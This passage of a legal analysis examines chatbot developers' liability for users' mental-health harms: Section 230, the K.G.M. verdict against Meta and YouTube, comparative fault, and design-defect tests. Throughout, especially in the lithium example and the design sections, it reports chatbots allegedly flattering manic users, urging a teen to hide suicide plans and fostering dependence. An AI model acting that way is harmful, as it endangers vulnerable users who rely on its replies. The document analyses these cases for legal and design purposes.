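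State courts have added to the disagreement. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state sue Meta. The ruling "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" the Section 230 defence there, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026). In November, New York's highest court dismissed suits by victims of the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, who claimed that social media had radicalised the gunman. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the judges relied on Section 230 only for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the complaints did not identify those services' addictive features. The claims against Meta, Google and Reddit failed on proximate cause.

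Facebook in *Force* and the network in *Dyroff* passed on what other people had written, so neither case protects a company that wrote the message itself. And if selecting a video is TikTok's own speech, as in *Anderson*, then composing a reply must be the developer's own speech. A chatbot plaintiff therefore needs the argument from design mainly as a fallback, in case a judge decides that the words came from the user or the people who wrote the training data.

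### A quotation, a summary and an original reply

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder has been sleeping three hours a night. He asks a chatbot with web search whether he can stop taking his lithium.

In the first version of the story, the chatbot finds a forum and copies a post by a stranger who stopped in the spring and has never felt better. The stranger provided that information, so Section 230 probably bars a claim that the chatbot should not have passed it on. *Anderson* might not help the man even in the Third Circuit, because the judges suggested that TikTok would look more like a store of other people's videos if the girl had searched for the video. The defence would fail if the model had invented the quotation, and it would not cover anything the model added, such as a remark that the stranger's case sounded just like the man's.

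In the second version, the chatbot summarises a hospital's web page. The page warns patients never to stop lithium without a doctor's supervision, but the summary reports only that many patients stop. Kozinski considered a very similar example in *Roommates.com*, in which a user writes that someone "did not steal the artwork" and an editor deletes the "not". The editor is responsible for the libel. By the same reasoning, the developer would be responsible for the summary, because its system turned safe advice into dangerous advice.

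An accurate summary of a bad page is harder to classify. The danger was in the original, and condensing a page is close to the ordinary meaning of "digest", but every sentence is new. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns companies that even a summary of user reviews may count as new content. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a ruling that supports this view. A court held that the data broker LiveRamp was a provider of the dossiers it compiled on people, although not all the material in them was its own. The better answer is probably to protect a summary to the extent that the harmful statement was already in the source, because the summary then adds nothing to the harm. That is only a prediction, and a judge who reads "in part" literally could decide otherwise.

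Section 230 should not cover the chatbot's message in the third version, which tells the user that he has never thought so clearly and should trust himself. No outside author provided that message. The developer could argue that the chatbot was only reflecting the user's own words, because he had already told it how clear-headed he felt. But he had asked a question, and the chatbot gave him a second opinion in favour of stopping.

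Most of the replies described in the chatbot suits are of the third kind. Bowen Wan's case may be mixed. OpenAI could argue that a schedule for reducing an epilepsy drug came from published medical information, but it would be much harder to argue this about the alleged advice not to mention the plan to her doctor.

### Where developers have raised the defence

OpenAI pleaded Section 230 as a defence in its November 2025 answer in *Raine*. Pleading a defence only puts it on record, and no ruling on this one had been reported by early December 2026.

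Character.AI did not claim Section 230 protection in *Garcia* (Fortune, 2025), so *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) wrongly reports that the judge rejected such a claim.

In the Florida State case, Vandana Joshi's lawyers tried to answer a Section 230 defence before OpenAI could raise it. Brown quotes their complaint, which describes ChatGPT as a product that "engages in direct and active communications with users" rather than "a passive repository for information". They also argue that OpenAI helps create and develop the information in ChatGPT's replies, which would make OpenAI a content provider. Law360's summaries of the later filings mention duty, knowledge and the First Amendment but not Section 230, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has raised the defence.

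A Section 230 defence could end a whole case, but OpenAI also seems not to have raised it in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia suit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely connected with embezzlement. The company won in 2025 on ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI had no reason to risk a bad ruling on Section 230 when it could win without that defence. Such a ruling would be cited against it in later cases.

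The Section 230 defence is also hard to combine with a free speech defence. A developer that convinces a judge that the output is its own protected expression has nearly conceded that no one else provided it, which is how TikTok lost in *Anderson*. In *Garcia*, Character.AI avoided some of this difficulty by relying on its users' right to receive speech, which does not require the company to be the speaker.

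The closest rulings concern advertising. According to Crowell & Moring, federal judges in California considered in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) whether Meta's AI tools had contributed enough to other people's advertisements for the company to lose its Section 230 protection. In both cases, the court treated this as a question of fact, so Meta could not win on it at the start of the case. If enhancing a customer's advertisement can be enough to lose protection, writing a whole reply surely can be too. But in August 2026, Crowell & Moring said no court had yet faced the question for newer generative products.

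A developer that raises Section 230 may also gain less from it than it would have a few years ago. On August 10, 2026, in an appeal by Meta, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not a right to avoid being sued, so a company that loses on it early in a case cannot appeal straight away. According to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026), the ruling let about 2,400 social media suits go ahead without deciding whether Section 230 covers them. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that early dismissal was the law's main benefit. That is a serious worry for a small forum that cannot afford years of litigation, but less so for OpenAI. The ruling binds the federal judges hearing *Gavalas* and the Tumbler Ridge suits, but not the state judge overseeing the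 coordinated ChatGPT cases.

Section 230 still blocks many suits over other people's content. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California used it to dismiss a claim about scam apps in Google's app store, but allowed the complaint to be rewritten. Meta is also relying on Section 230 to challenge a jury's verdict for a young woman who said social media had harmed her.

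### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question by amending the statute. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 protection from any claim involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

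The bill's wording was so broad that a forum using AI to translate a user's libellous post accurately might have lost its protection, even though a person had written the libel. A narrower bill could remove protection only for content that the service's own model generates, which the present law arguably does already.

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin took another approach in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn. This would strengthen the argument, borrowed from *Lemmon*, that such suits treat the developer as a manufacturer, not a publisher. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that either chamber had passed it.

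Legislation looks unlikely to pass. In June 2026, Marcus wrote in *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all* that a bill he supported had never, as far as he knew, come to a vote. He cited the tracking site GovTrack's estimate that it had a 1 percent chance of becoming law, and thought even that might be optimistic given the well-funded opposition.

A new law might also come too late for the families now in court. Judges presume that a statute does not change liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so, so they would probably still have to decide how the 1996 wording applies to the conversations in *Raine*.

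## The K.G.M. trial: dividing fault with a vulnerable user

If Section 230 does not stop a chatbot suit, jurors may have to decide how much blame belongs to a user who was already vulnerable. As of early December 2026, no verdict had been reported in a chatbot suit over a death or mental injury. The closest comparison is a Los Angeles trial held early that year, in which a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, blamed Instagram and YouTube for worsening her mental health. She won, but the court did not ask the jurors to assign her a share of the fault.

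### A difficult childhood, used by both sides

Kaley started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), she claimed that features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications had kept her using the apps compulsively and worsened her mental health. Other users bullied her on the apps, but she testified that staying away felt worse. She sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

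The two remaining companies based their defence on her early childhood. They told jurors that her mother had abused her verbally and physically, that her father had left when she was 3, and that she had feared her sister would die by suicide. They pointed out that social media had come up only occasionally in her treatment and that nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction. A Meta spokesperson said the jury's only task was to "decide if those struggles would have existed without Instagram" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*).

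Kaley's lawyers used the same history to argue that the companies had preyed on a vulnerable girl. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jurors a picture of a lion near a herd of gazelles and said that lions go after the weakest. He explained the gap in her medical records by saying that a girl who told a therapist how much she used her phone risked losing it.

Kaley claimed that Instagram had made her troubles worse, not that it had caused all of them, so Meta asked the wrong question. She might have been less ill without Instagram even if her adolescence had still been miserable.

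### The questions and the verdict

The jurors answered seven questions about each company. Two on Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta were whether the company had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." The other five concerned warnings, including whether Meta knew or should have known of a likely danger to minors who used Instagram in a foreseeable way.

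That question concerned minors in general, so Kaley did not have to prove that Meta should have expected a user with her history. Sheila Watters, by contrast, had alleged a danger only to fragile children.

Lanier explained "substantial factor" with a cupcake, which contains very little baking soda but would not rise without it. The analogy shows that a small cause can matter. It does not help with the harder problem of determining what the apps had done to Kaley, which the companies disputed, because the effect of baking soda on a cake is already known.

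On March 25, 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jurors answered yes to every question about Meta. A second *Verdict Form* (2026) records the same answers for YouTube. The jurors split 10 to 2 on negligence and harm, and nine votes were enough. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent from Meta and 30 percent from Google. They also found that both companies had acted with malice, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. Two jurors told reporters that they had started from what an average person might earn, then considered what Kaley had been through and what work she could now do. Compensation was awarded as a single figure, so it does not show whether they discounted for illness she would have had anyway.

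On a third *Verdict Form*, on damages, the jurors were to divide responsibility between Meta and YouTube, with the shares totalling 100 percent. It had no line for Kaley, her mother or the companies that had settled. Yet in October 2025 the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had refused to strike the defences in three of the coordinated suits, leaving the companies free to argue about the division of fault, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* (2025). There is no explanation on the form for leaving the other names out. This is a guess, but the companies may have thought that the sympathy they would lose by blaming a child outweighed any reduction in damages.

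### Objections to the rulings

In November 2025, in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl refused to end the case by summary judgment. Meta argued that infinite scroll only led Kaley to other people's posts. Kuhl answered that a feature that drew her into compulsive viewing could itself have harmed her, and that Meta could still argue to the jury that the posts were to blame. She also let the failure-to-warn claim go to the jury. Kaley had not read Instagram's terms of service, but her mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the harms.

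The law professor Eric Goldman found serious flaws in the pre-trial rulings on free speech and Section 230 (Norwick, *AI and Online Child-Safety Dominate Agenda at San Francisco Digital Conference*, 2026). After the verdict, YouTube's lawyers similarly argued that Kaley had "directly targeted speech" by attacking likes, notifications and curated feeds (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026).

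This objection has some force, because people wouldn't scroll for hours without content to look at, so content always plays some part in the harm. But when Kuhl upheld the verdict in June 2026, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports. She added that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

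One way to test her reasoning is to imagine the same videos with and without autoplay. If a girl watches two videos and goes to bed without autoplay, but watches until three in the morning with it, autoplay accounts for the difference. The test works well for autoplay and notifications but less well for recommendations, because changing the recommendations also changes which videos she sees.

The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* suggests that the companies may also argue on appeal that the proof of causation was too weak. Before the trial, Kaley's evidence against YouTube included her own testimony that it had contributed to her addiction, and an expert's opinion that features like autoplay could cause this kind of harm, which is evidence of general causation only. But appeal judges rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, so the companies probably have a better chance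 on the legal questions.

On the separate issue of punitive damages, YouTube's lawyers argued that nothing showed the company had actually believed it was harming young people. Kuhl disagreed about both YouTube and Meta. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) quotes her finding of substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors.

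### Appeals and settlements

Meta and Google filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). No decision had been reported by early December. Unlike the verdict, a published appellate ruling would bind California's trial judges, including the one hearing the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' depression, anxiety and eating disorders, ended without a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2 (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). A California appeals court has refused to revive four school districts' negligence claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools'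 Social Media Suits*. The districts were not users of the apps, so their defeat is weak evidence of how Kaley's appeal will turn out.

### How far a feed resembles a chatbot

Chatbot plaintiffs can copy much of Kaley's case, since they also accuse companies of designing products to hold the attention of people who find them hard to put down. According to a New York Times reporter's account of the trial, relayed by Norwick, Kaley's lawyers compared infinite scroll and notifications to slot machines and cigarettes. Jurors told the reporter that employees' private discussions of the products had persuaded them. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI will want documents showing similar discussions about sycophancy.

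Plaintiffs suing chatbot developers will find it much harder to keep content out of the trial. Kaley's lawyers never showed the jury screenshots of what she had seen. Adam Raine's parents could hardly leave out his chats, because their main complaint is about what ChatGPT told him. Relying on ChatGPT's replies weakens a Section 230 defence, since no other user wrote them, but it strengthens a free speech defence. At the same conference, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that chatbot output should largely receive the same protection as Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". Another scholar, Mackenzie Austin, argued that chatbot output is not protected speech because a chatbot doesn't understand what it is expressing.

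Chatbot plaintiffs may find it easier to prove causation. Kaley's harm built up over years of scrolling, and no single post had to be decisive. But a chat log may contain one reply, sent at a critical moment, that a jury can connect to what the user did next.

But Kaley was a small child when she started, and she survived. Her jurors did not have to consider whether an adult had chosen to ignore a risk, or whether a suicide broke the chain of causation. The adults now suing chatbot companies, and the families of those who died, will face both arguments.

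### Comparative fault in California and elsewhere

Until 1975, an injured Californian who had been even slightly careless usually recovered nothing. The state's Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab*. Nga Li turned left across oncoming traffic, and a taxi speeding through a yellow light hit her car. The trial judge found that she had been careless too, so she lost. The Supreme Court adopted "pure" comparative fault, which reduces a plaintiff's damages in proportion to her share of the fault, however large that share. It rejected a version that gives nothing to a plaintiff who is mostly to blame, because that would merely move "the lottery aspect" of the old rule to a different point.

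Three years later, in *Daly v. General Motors*, the court extended comparative fault to strict product liability. Kirk Daly's car hit a freeway divider, and he was thrown through a door whose latch was allegedly defective. There was evidence that he had been drinking and had not worn his seat belt. Opponents objected that a jury would have nothing to compare with the driver's fault, because strict liability does not depend on the maker's fault. The majority accepted that the two ideas differ in theory but trusted juries to compare them anyway.

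Before *Daly*, a plaintiff's ordinary carelessness did not reduce a strict liability award, but knowingly taking the risk of a defect defeated the claim. Since *Daly*, either one normally just reduces the award, which helps chatbot developers when a user was careless but hurts them when the user knowingly took the risk.

Most states chose the version that California rejected. In Texas, for example, a plaintiff who is more than 50 percent responsible recovers nothing, and Florida adopted the same limit for most negligence and product claims in 2023. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still largely follow the old rule, under which any carelessness by the plaintiff that contributed to the injury can defeat a negligence claim.

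Suppose that a chatbot user suffers a loss of $10 million and the jury has already found the developer liable. The user's award then depends on his share of the fault and on the state:

| User's share of fault | Pure comparative fault (California) | No recovery above 50 percent (Texas, Florida) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $10 million | $10 million |
| 30 percent | $7 million | $7 million |
| 60 percent | $4 million | Nothing |

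The two rules differ only in the last row. A user who is exactly 50 percent at fault gets $5 million under either rule. At 51 percent, he gets $4.9 million in California and nothing in Texas, although no jury can measure fault that precisely. A developer therefore has much more to gain in Texas or Florida than in California from evidence that a user ignored warnings or bypassed a safeguard.

It can also gain by blaming other people. California makes each defendant pay only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain, while any defendant can be made to pay all the economic losses that remain after the plaintiff's own share comes off. If $4 million of the $10 million is medical bills and lost earnings, and the jury puts 30 percent of the fault on the user, 50 percent on the developer and 20 percent on a relative, the developer owes

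$4,000,000 × 0.70 + $6,000,000 × 0.50 = $5,800,000

If the relative's share had fallen on the developer instead, it would have owed $7 million.

In a wrongful death suit, the dead person's share of the fault also reduces the family's award. A jury can apply the separate discount for illness that the user would have suffered anyway, so an unwell user who acted carelessly may have their damages reduced twice. Jurors should take care not to count the illness itself in both reductions.

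### Choosing the percentage

Jurors get little help in translating the facts of a case into percentages of fault. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that they use the interaction log to find the point where the system departed from what the user had authorised. If a user tells an AI agent to arrange meetings at a conference and it commits him to an expensive sponsorship, the departure is easy to find. Yao applies the same idea to a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm without being told to, a scenario based partly on *Garcia*.

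The idea suits agents that carry out tasks better than it suits conversation. A man who chats about his life has not authorised any particular task, and if he raised the delusion himself, it is unclear who departed from what. A jury can still use the log to see who proposed each step. If ChatGPT urged Adam not to leave a sign of his plans, as his parents allege, a jury should hesitate to count his silence as his own fault.

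California's AB 316 is a law that prevents developers from arguing in their defense that their AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it still lets them blame the user.

### Children, and adults with a mental illness

Before jurors can assign a user a share of fault, they need to know how careful the user should have been. California holds a child, as in *Bunch*, to the standard of a careful child of similar age and experience, and children under five generally cannot be negligent. A child who takes on a dangerous adult activity, such as driving, must meet the adult standard, but getting homework help from a chatbot is not that kind of activity. Under the child standard, a jury could hardly have faulted Kaley for failing to resist autoplay at 6, though it might expect more of a 16-year-old.

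Adults with a mental illness get less allowance, and as defendants they normally get none. In *Bashi v. Wodarz* (1996), a California appeal court held that a driver could not escape liability for a crash by showing that a sudden mental breakdown had made her lose control. Courts usually justify this rule by saying that an innocent victim needs compensation and that mental illness is easy to fake.

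The first of those reasons hardly applies when the ill person is the one injured, and courts disagree about how to judge that person's own carelessness. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's Supreme Court judged a suicidal hospital patient by her own mental capacity. Wisconsin's Supreme Court was stricter in *Jankee v. Clark County* (2000). A man with bipolar disorder, who had stopped taking his medicine, was hurt while trying to escape from a county psychiatric unit. The court compared him with a reasonable person who had no such illness, and he lost. *De Martini v. Alexander Sanitarium*, a California appeal decision from 1961, seems closer to New Jersey's approach, but it is old and concerned a patient in an institution.

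For someone like Michael Lines, who came to believe that ChatGPT was God, this disagreement could matter more than any other point about fault. If jurors take his mania into account, they may find that he was about as careful as he could be, especially since he told ChatGPT he was afraid he was delusional. If they have to compare him with a healthy man, who would have closed the app, they could assign him a large share of the fault. In a state with a 50 percent limit, the illness that made the replies dangerous to him might then also prevent him from recovering any damages.

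The more lenient standard seems fairer, though it does not excuse everything. A man who knows that sleepless nights bring on his mania can be careless while he is still well, by staying up with a chatbot or skipping his medicine. A jury can reasonably count that against him, but it should not count what he did after the episode had taken away his judgment.

### When the defendant cannot blame the patient

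In some cases the user's fault does not count at all. In *P.W. v. Children's Hospital Colorado* (2016), a hospital admitted a boy to its secure psychiatric unit knowing he was actively suicidal. He attempted suicide there and survived with severe brain damage. His father sued, and the hospital argued that the boy's negligence should reduce the damages.

The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that defence. The hospital had admitted a patient it knew to be suicidal, and so had taken on a duty to use reasonable care to stop him from harming himself. That duty subsumed his own duty to look after himself. Otherwise the hospital could have reduced its liability by pointing to the act it had undertaken to prevent. It could still argue that it had used reasonable care, or that better care would have made no difference. Indiana's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about a jail in *Sauders v.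 County of Steuben* (1998).

A chatbot developer probably does not owe that kind of duty, because it controls only the conversation. It may have as much warning as the hospital did, as the Raines allege OpenAI had. But the hospital had also taken charge of its patient. It controlled his room and could watch him all night, and his family had put him in its care for that purpose.

A chatbot user looks more like an outpatient. In *Hobart v. Shin* (1998), a student died by suicide while a doctor was treating her for depression, and the Illinois Supreme Court let the doctor argue that the student had been negligent. If a doctor who knows that a patient is depressed can raise comparative fault, a software company can expect to raise it too.

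Plaintiffs have a narrower argument from product cases. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), a young man's hand was crushed in a punch press that had no safety guard. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer could not blame him, because a guard would have protected him from the mistake he made. The families could similarly argue that chatbots have safeguards against self-harm because some users are suicidal, so a developer that carelessly let those safeguards fail should not be able to blame a suicidal user for his suicide. This is a good argument, but California courts have generally let juries compare fault in product cases since *Daly*, so a judge there may well leave the point to the jury.

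A developer's promises could also bring it closer to the hospital's position. If a company sells a chatbot as a source of mental health care, or tells parents that it will alert them when a child is in danger, a family may rely on it and become less watchful. A court would then have more reason to apply *P.W.*, at least to the task the company had taken on. Such a rule could discourage companies from offering this help, but a court could reduce that risk by limiting the rule to what the company promised. A firm that agreed to send alerts would then lose the defence only when it carelessly failed to send one.

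## What the rules require of model design

Jurors divide fault only after finding that the developer did something wrong. In a chatbot case, the alleged wrong is usually a design choice, such as how readily the model agrees with people or what it does when someone mentions suicide. The developer makes that choice for every user, before it knows anything about the plaintiff. Jurors give vulnerable users little weight when they ask what ordinary consumers expect of a product, but much more when they weigh a design's risks against its benefits, or the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

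### Two tests for a defective design

In *Barker*, the case about the high-lift loader, the Supreme Court of California set out two tests for a design defect. A design is defective if the product falls below "ordinary consumer expectations as to safety", or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, jurors consider how likely and how serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users. Once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, which helps the plaintiff considerably when the maker has all the test results. Many other states instead follow the Third Restatement, which requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

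In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the same court limited the consumer-expectations test. Terri Soule broke both ankles when another car hit her Camaro and a wheel crushed the floor under her feet. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could rely on what ordinary consumers expect. The court held that this was a mistake in such a "complex case", according to the opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, but it let Soule keep her verdict because the mistake had made no difference. A passage quoted in *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999) reserves the test for cases where "the everyday experience of the product's users" is enough to show that the design was unsafe. The test would cover a car that explodes at a red light, but not Soule's case, because few people know how a wheel should behave in a collision.

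A plaintiff who relies on the consumer expectations test alone takes a serious risk. In *Harcourt v. Tesla* (reprinted in Counsel Stack, 2026), a woman left her key fob in a car she had owned for four days. Her two-year-old climbed in and started the car, which hit the mother. She chose to argue only consumer expectations, and the appeal court agreed with the trial judge that she had not shown any "commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions" about a toddler starting a car.

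Some claims against chatbot developers would pass the *Soule* test. Jurors need no expert to tell them that a chatbot should not urge a boy to hide his suicide plans from his family, but they would need one to decide whether a model should have noticed a pattern spread over 400 messages, or whether its training gave too much weight to users' approval. Publicity could weaken the test over time, because if everyone learns that chatbots flatter people, an ordinary consumer may no longer expect anything better.

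The risk-benefit test protects vulnerable users better than the consumer-expectations test. A design that endangers only people with mania might meet an ordinary consumer's expectations, but under the risk-benefit test jurors count the harm to everyone the design endangers. If that harm is death, the risks can outweigh the benefits even when the design endangers only a small minority.

### The Hand formula and a million users at risk

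In negligence, the best-known way of weighing a precaution comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the burden of adequate precautions (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

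B < P × L

Hand thought it fair to expect someone on board during working hours, given how busy the harbour was. When a precaution would reduce the danger but not eliminate it, its cost should be weighed against the reduction in expected loss.

OpenAI's published figures make it possible to try this on a chatbot. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many weekly ChatGPT users show certain signs of trouble. By September 2026 the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

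| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users (October 2025) | Number among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 840,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.8 million |

These are rough numbers. The shares may have changed in a year, some people belong in more than one row, and the 1.2 billion may include people who use OpenAI's other products. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates substantially. The numbers are also not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

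The rest of this example uses invented figures. Suppose that over a year careless replies lead to the death of one in 100,000 of the 1.8 million people in the first row. That is 18 deaths. If we value each at $10 million, and a new safeguard would prevent half of them, the safeguard is worth

1,800,000 × (1 ÷ 100,000) × $10,000,000 × 0.5 = $90 million a year

A $20 million programme of clinical testing that achieved this would be well worth its cost, so OpenAI would be negligent not to run it. A start-up with 1.2 million users and the same share at risk would save only $90,000 a year with the same programme, and would not be negligent to do without it. (It might still be negligent to launch a companion app without borrowing the safeguards that larger companies had already developed.)

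A company's size does not change whether a safeguard is justified when the safeguard's cost rises with the number of users. If the safeguard wrongly flagged 2 percent of users who were not in danger, it would affect about 24 million of OpenAI's users. If irritation and lost help cost each of them $1 on average, the total would be $24 million, and the safeguard would still be justified. At $5 each, the total would be $120 million, which is more than the safeguard is worth. For a large developer, the safeguard's effect on users who were never in danger is therefore probably a more important cost than engineering.

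Scale also makes it harder to call the harm unforeseeable. Even if a danger affects only 0.15 percent of users, a company that expects to serve 1.8 million such people every week has to plan for them. The 1.8 million figure would also help a plaintiff under the allergic-user rule.

A developer's lawyers might hesitate to show a jury this calculation. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a boy was badly burned when a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire after a rear-end collision. There was evidence that Ford had weighed the cost of a safer tank against the expected injuries, and a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. A company is supposed to compare costs and risks, but jurors may punish it for deciding that the cheaper design is worth the deaths.

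### Long conversations and gradual warning signs

Most of the safeguards that plaintiffs want depend on the model's ability to tell that something is wrong. OpenAI's figures suggest that this ability can improve quickly. On a set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 gave the replies it wanted 92 percent of the time, up from 27 percent for the version released on August 15. The scores for self-harm and suicide rose from 77 to 91 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the new mental-health tests were built around cases its existing models handled badly, so the low starting score does not mean that most real conversations went wrong. A gain of that size in under two months is still good evidence that a safer design was feasible by the autumn of 2025, but it is weaker evidence that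 one was feasible that spring, when Adam Raine died.

OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations, where it had earlier admitted that its safeguards could fail. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports very different results. The researchers wrote scripts in which a user asks for help with ordinary tasks, such as answering a friend's message or cooking with whatever is in the kitchen, and also mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. None of the five amounts to a crisis alone, but together they should worry a careful listener. The researchers put all five in the 21st message of some conversations and spread them out in others. Three experienced mental-health support workers had decided beforehand what a good reply would be.

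Over more than 7,400 conversations, the results were:

| Models | Met the standard when the signs came together | Met it when the signs were spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26 to 59 percent | 3 to 6 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68 to 97 percent | 59 to 87 percent |

The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI's published chart for long conversations covers requests for self-harm instructions, which are much easier to recognise than signs of distress spread across messages, such as a skipped meal in one and a sleepless night in another. Distress is also easier to recognise when a user states it outright, as Michael Lines did when he told ChatGPT he was afraid he was delusional. The harder cases are probably more common, because people often reveal distress little by little.

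The gap between the models may help a plaintiff more than any single score. If Anthropic, which makes Claude, can sell a general-purpose assistant that detects scattered signs of vulnerability most of the time, a competitor will struggle to argue that nobody could have built one. The competitor can still reply that the test measures whether a model offered support, not whether it did any harm, and that it uses only nine scripted scenarios. A model released in 2026 also doesn't prove that such a model was possible in 2024. A plaintiff would also want to know how often the better models interrupt people who are well.

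### The designs that plaintiffs propose

Adam Raine's parents fault OpenAI for never stopping a conversation with their son. Ending the chat is the simplest safeguard, and it would have prevented the worst of the alleged replies, but it leaves a person in crisis alone. The support workers who advised Peart and colleagues set standards that ranged from finishing the task while gently suggesting help to setting the task aside and dealing with the danger. OpenAI has taken a middle course by passing sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. A court is more likely to expect this kind of redirection than a rule that every mention of suicide ends the chat, although it could reasonably expect a model to refuse to give particular information.

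Sycophancy is a better target for plaintiffs, because reducing it takes little away from healthy users. Cheng and colleagues, whose work Peart and colleagues summarise, found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, participants given a deliberately sycophantic assistant became almost as willing to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. A company that profits from frequent use therefore has a reason to leave some flattery in. OpenAI's clinicians judged that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations, so a less agreeable model can also be safer.

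Changing a model can also hurt people. Ramakrishnan collects reports of users who described the withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 as a bereavement. A developer could cite their distress as a drawback of the safer design, but their grief is also evidence of how dependent the earlier design had made them.

The evidence on simulated intimacy is thinner. In a four-week trial with 981 people, also described by Peart and colleagues, those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising, but this may be because lonely people used it more. OpenAI has shown that it can train a model to discourage dependence. Its October update raised compliance on its test for emotional reliance from 50 to 97 percent, though that result does not show whether users end up with more friends.

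Limits on memory could easily backfire. Plaintiffs object to memory because it lets a chatbot build a relationship with a user and resume a delusion from the night before. But a model that forgets everything at the end of each chat cannot connect a user's sleepless night on Monday with their talk of a mission on Thursday. A better design might keep the warning signs and discard the role play, though it would be hard to build.

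Age checks would not help most of the people now suing. Only two of the eight users described in the motion to coordinate the California cases were under 18. In a national survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, reported by Peart and colleagues, 13.1 percent had asked an AI assistant for mental-health advice, and the share was highest among those aged 18 to 21. Age checks are still valuable for children, whom a company can then protect with stricter defaults and alerts to parents, but they do not help a developer protect vulnerable adults.

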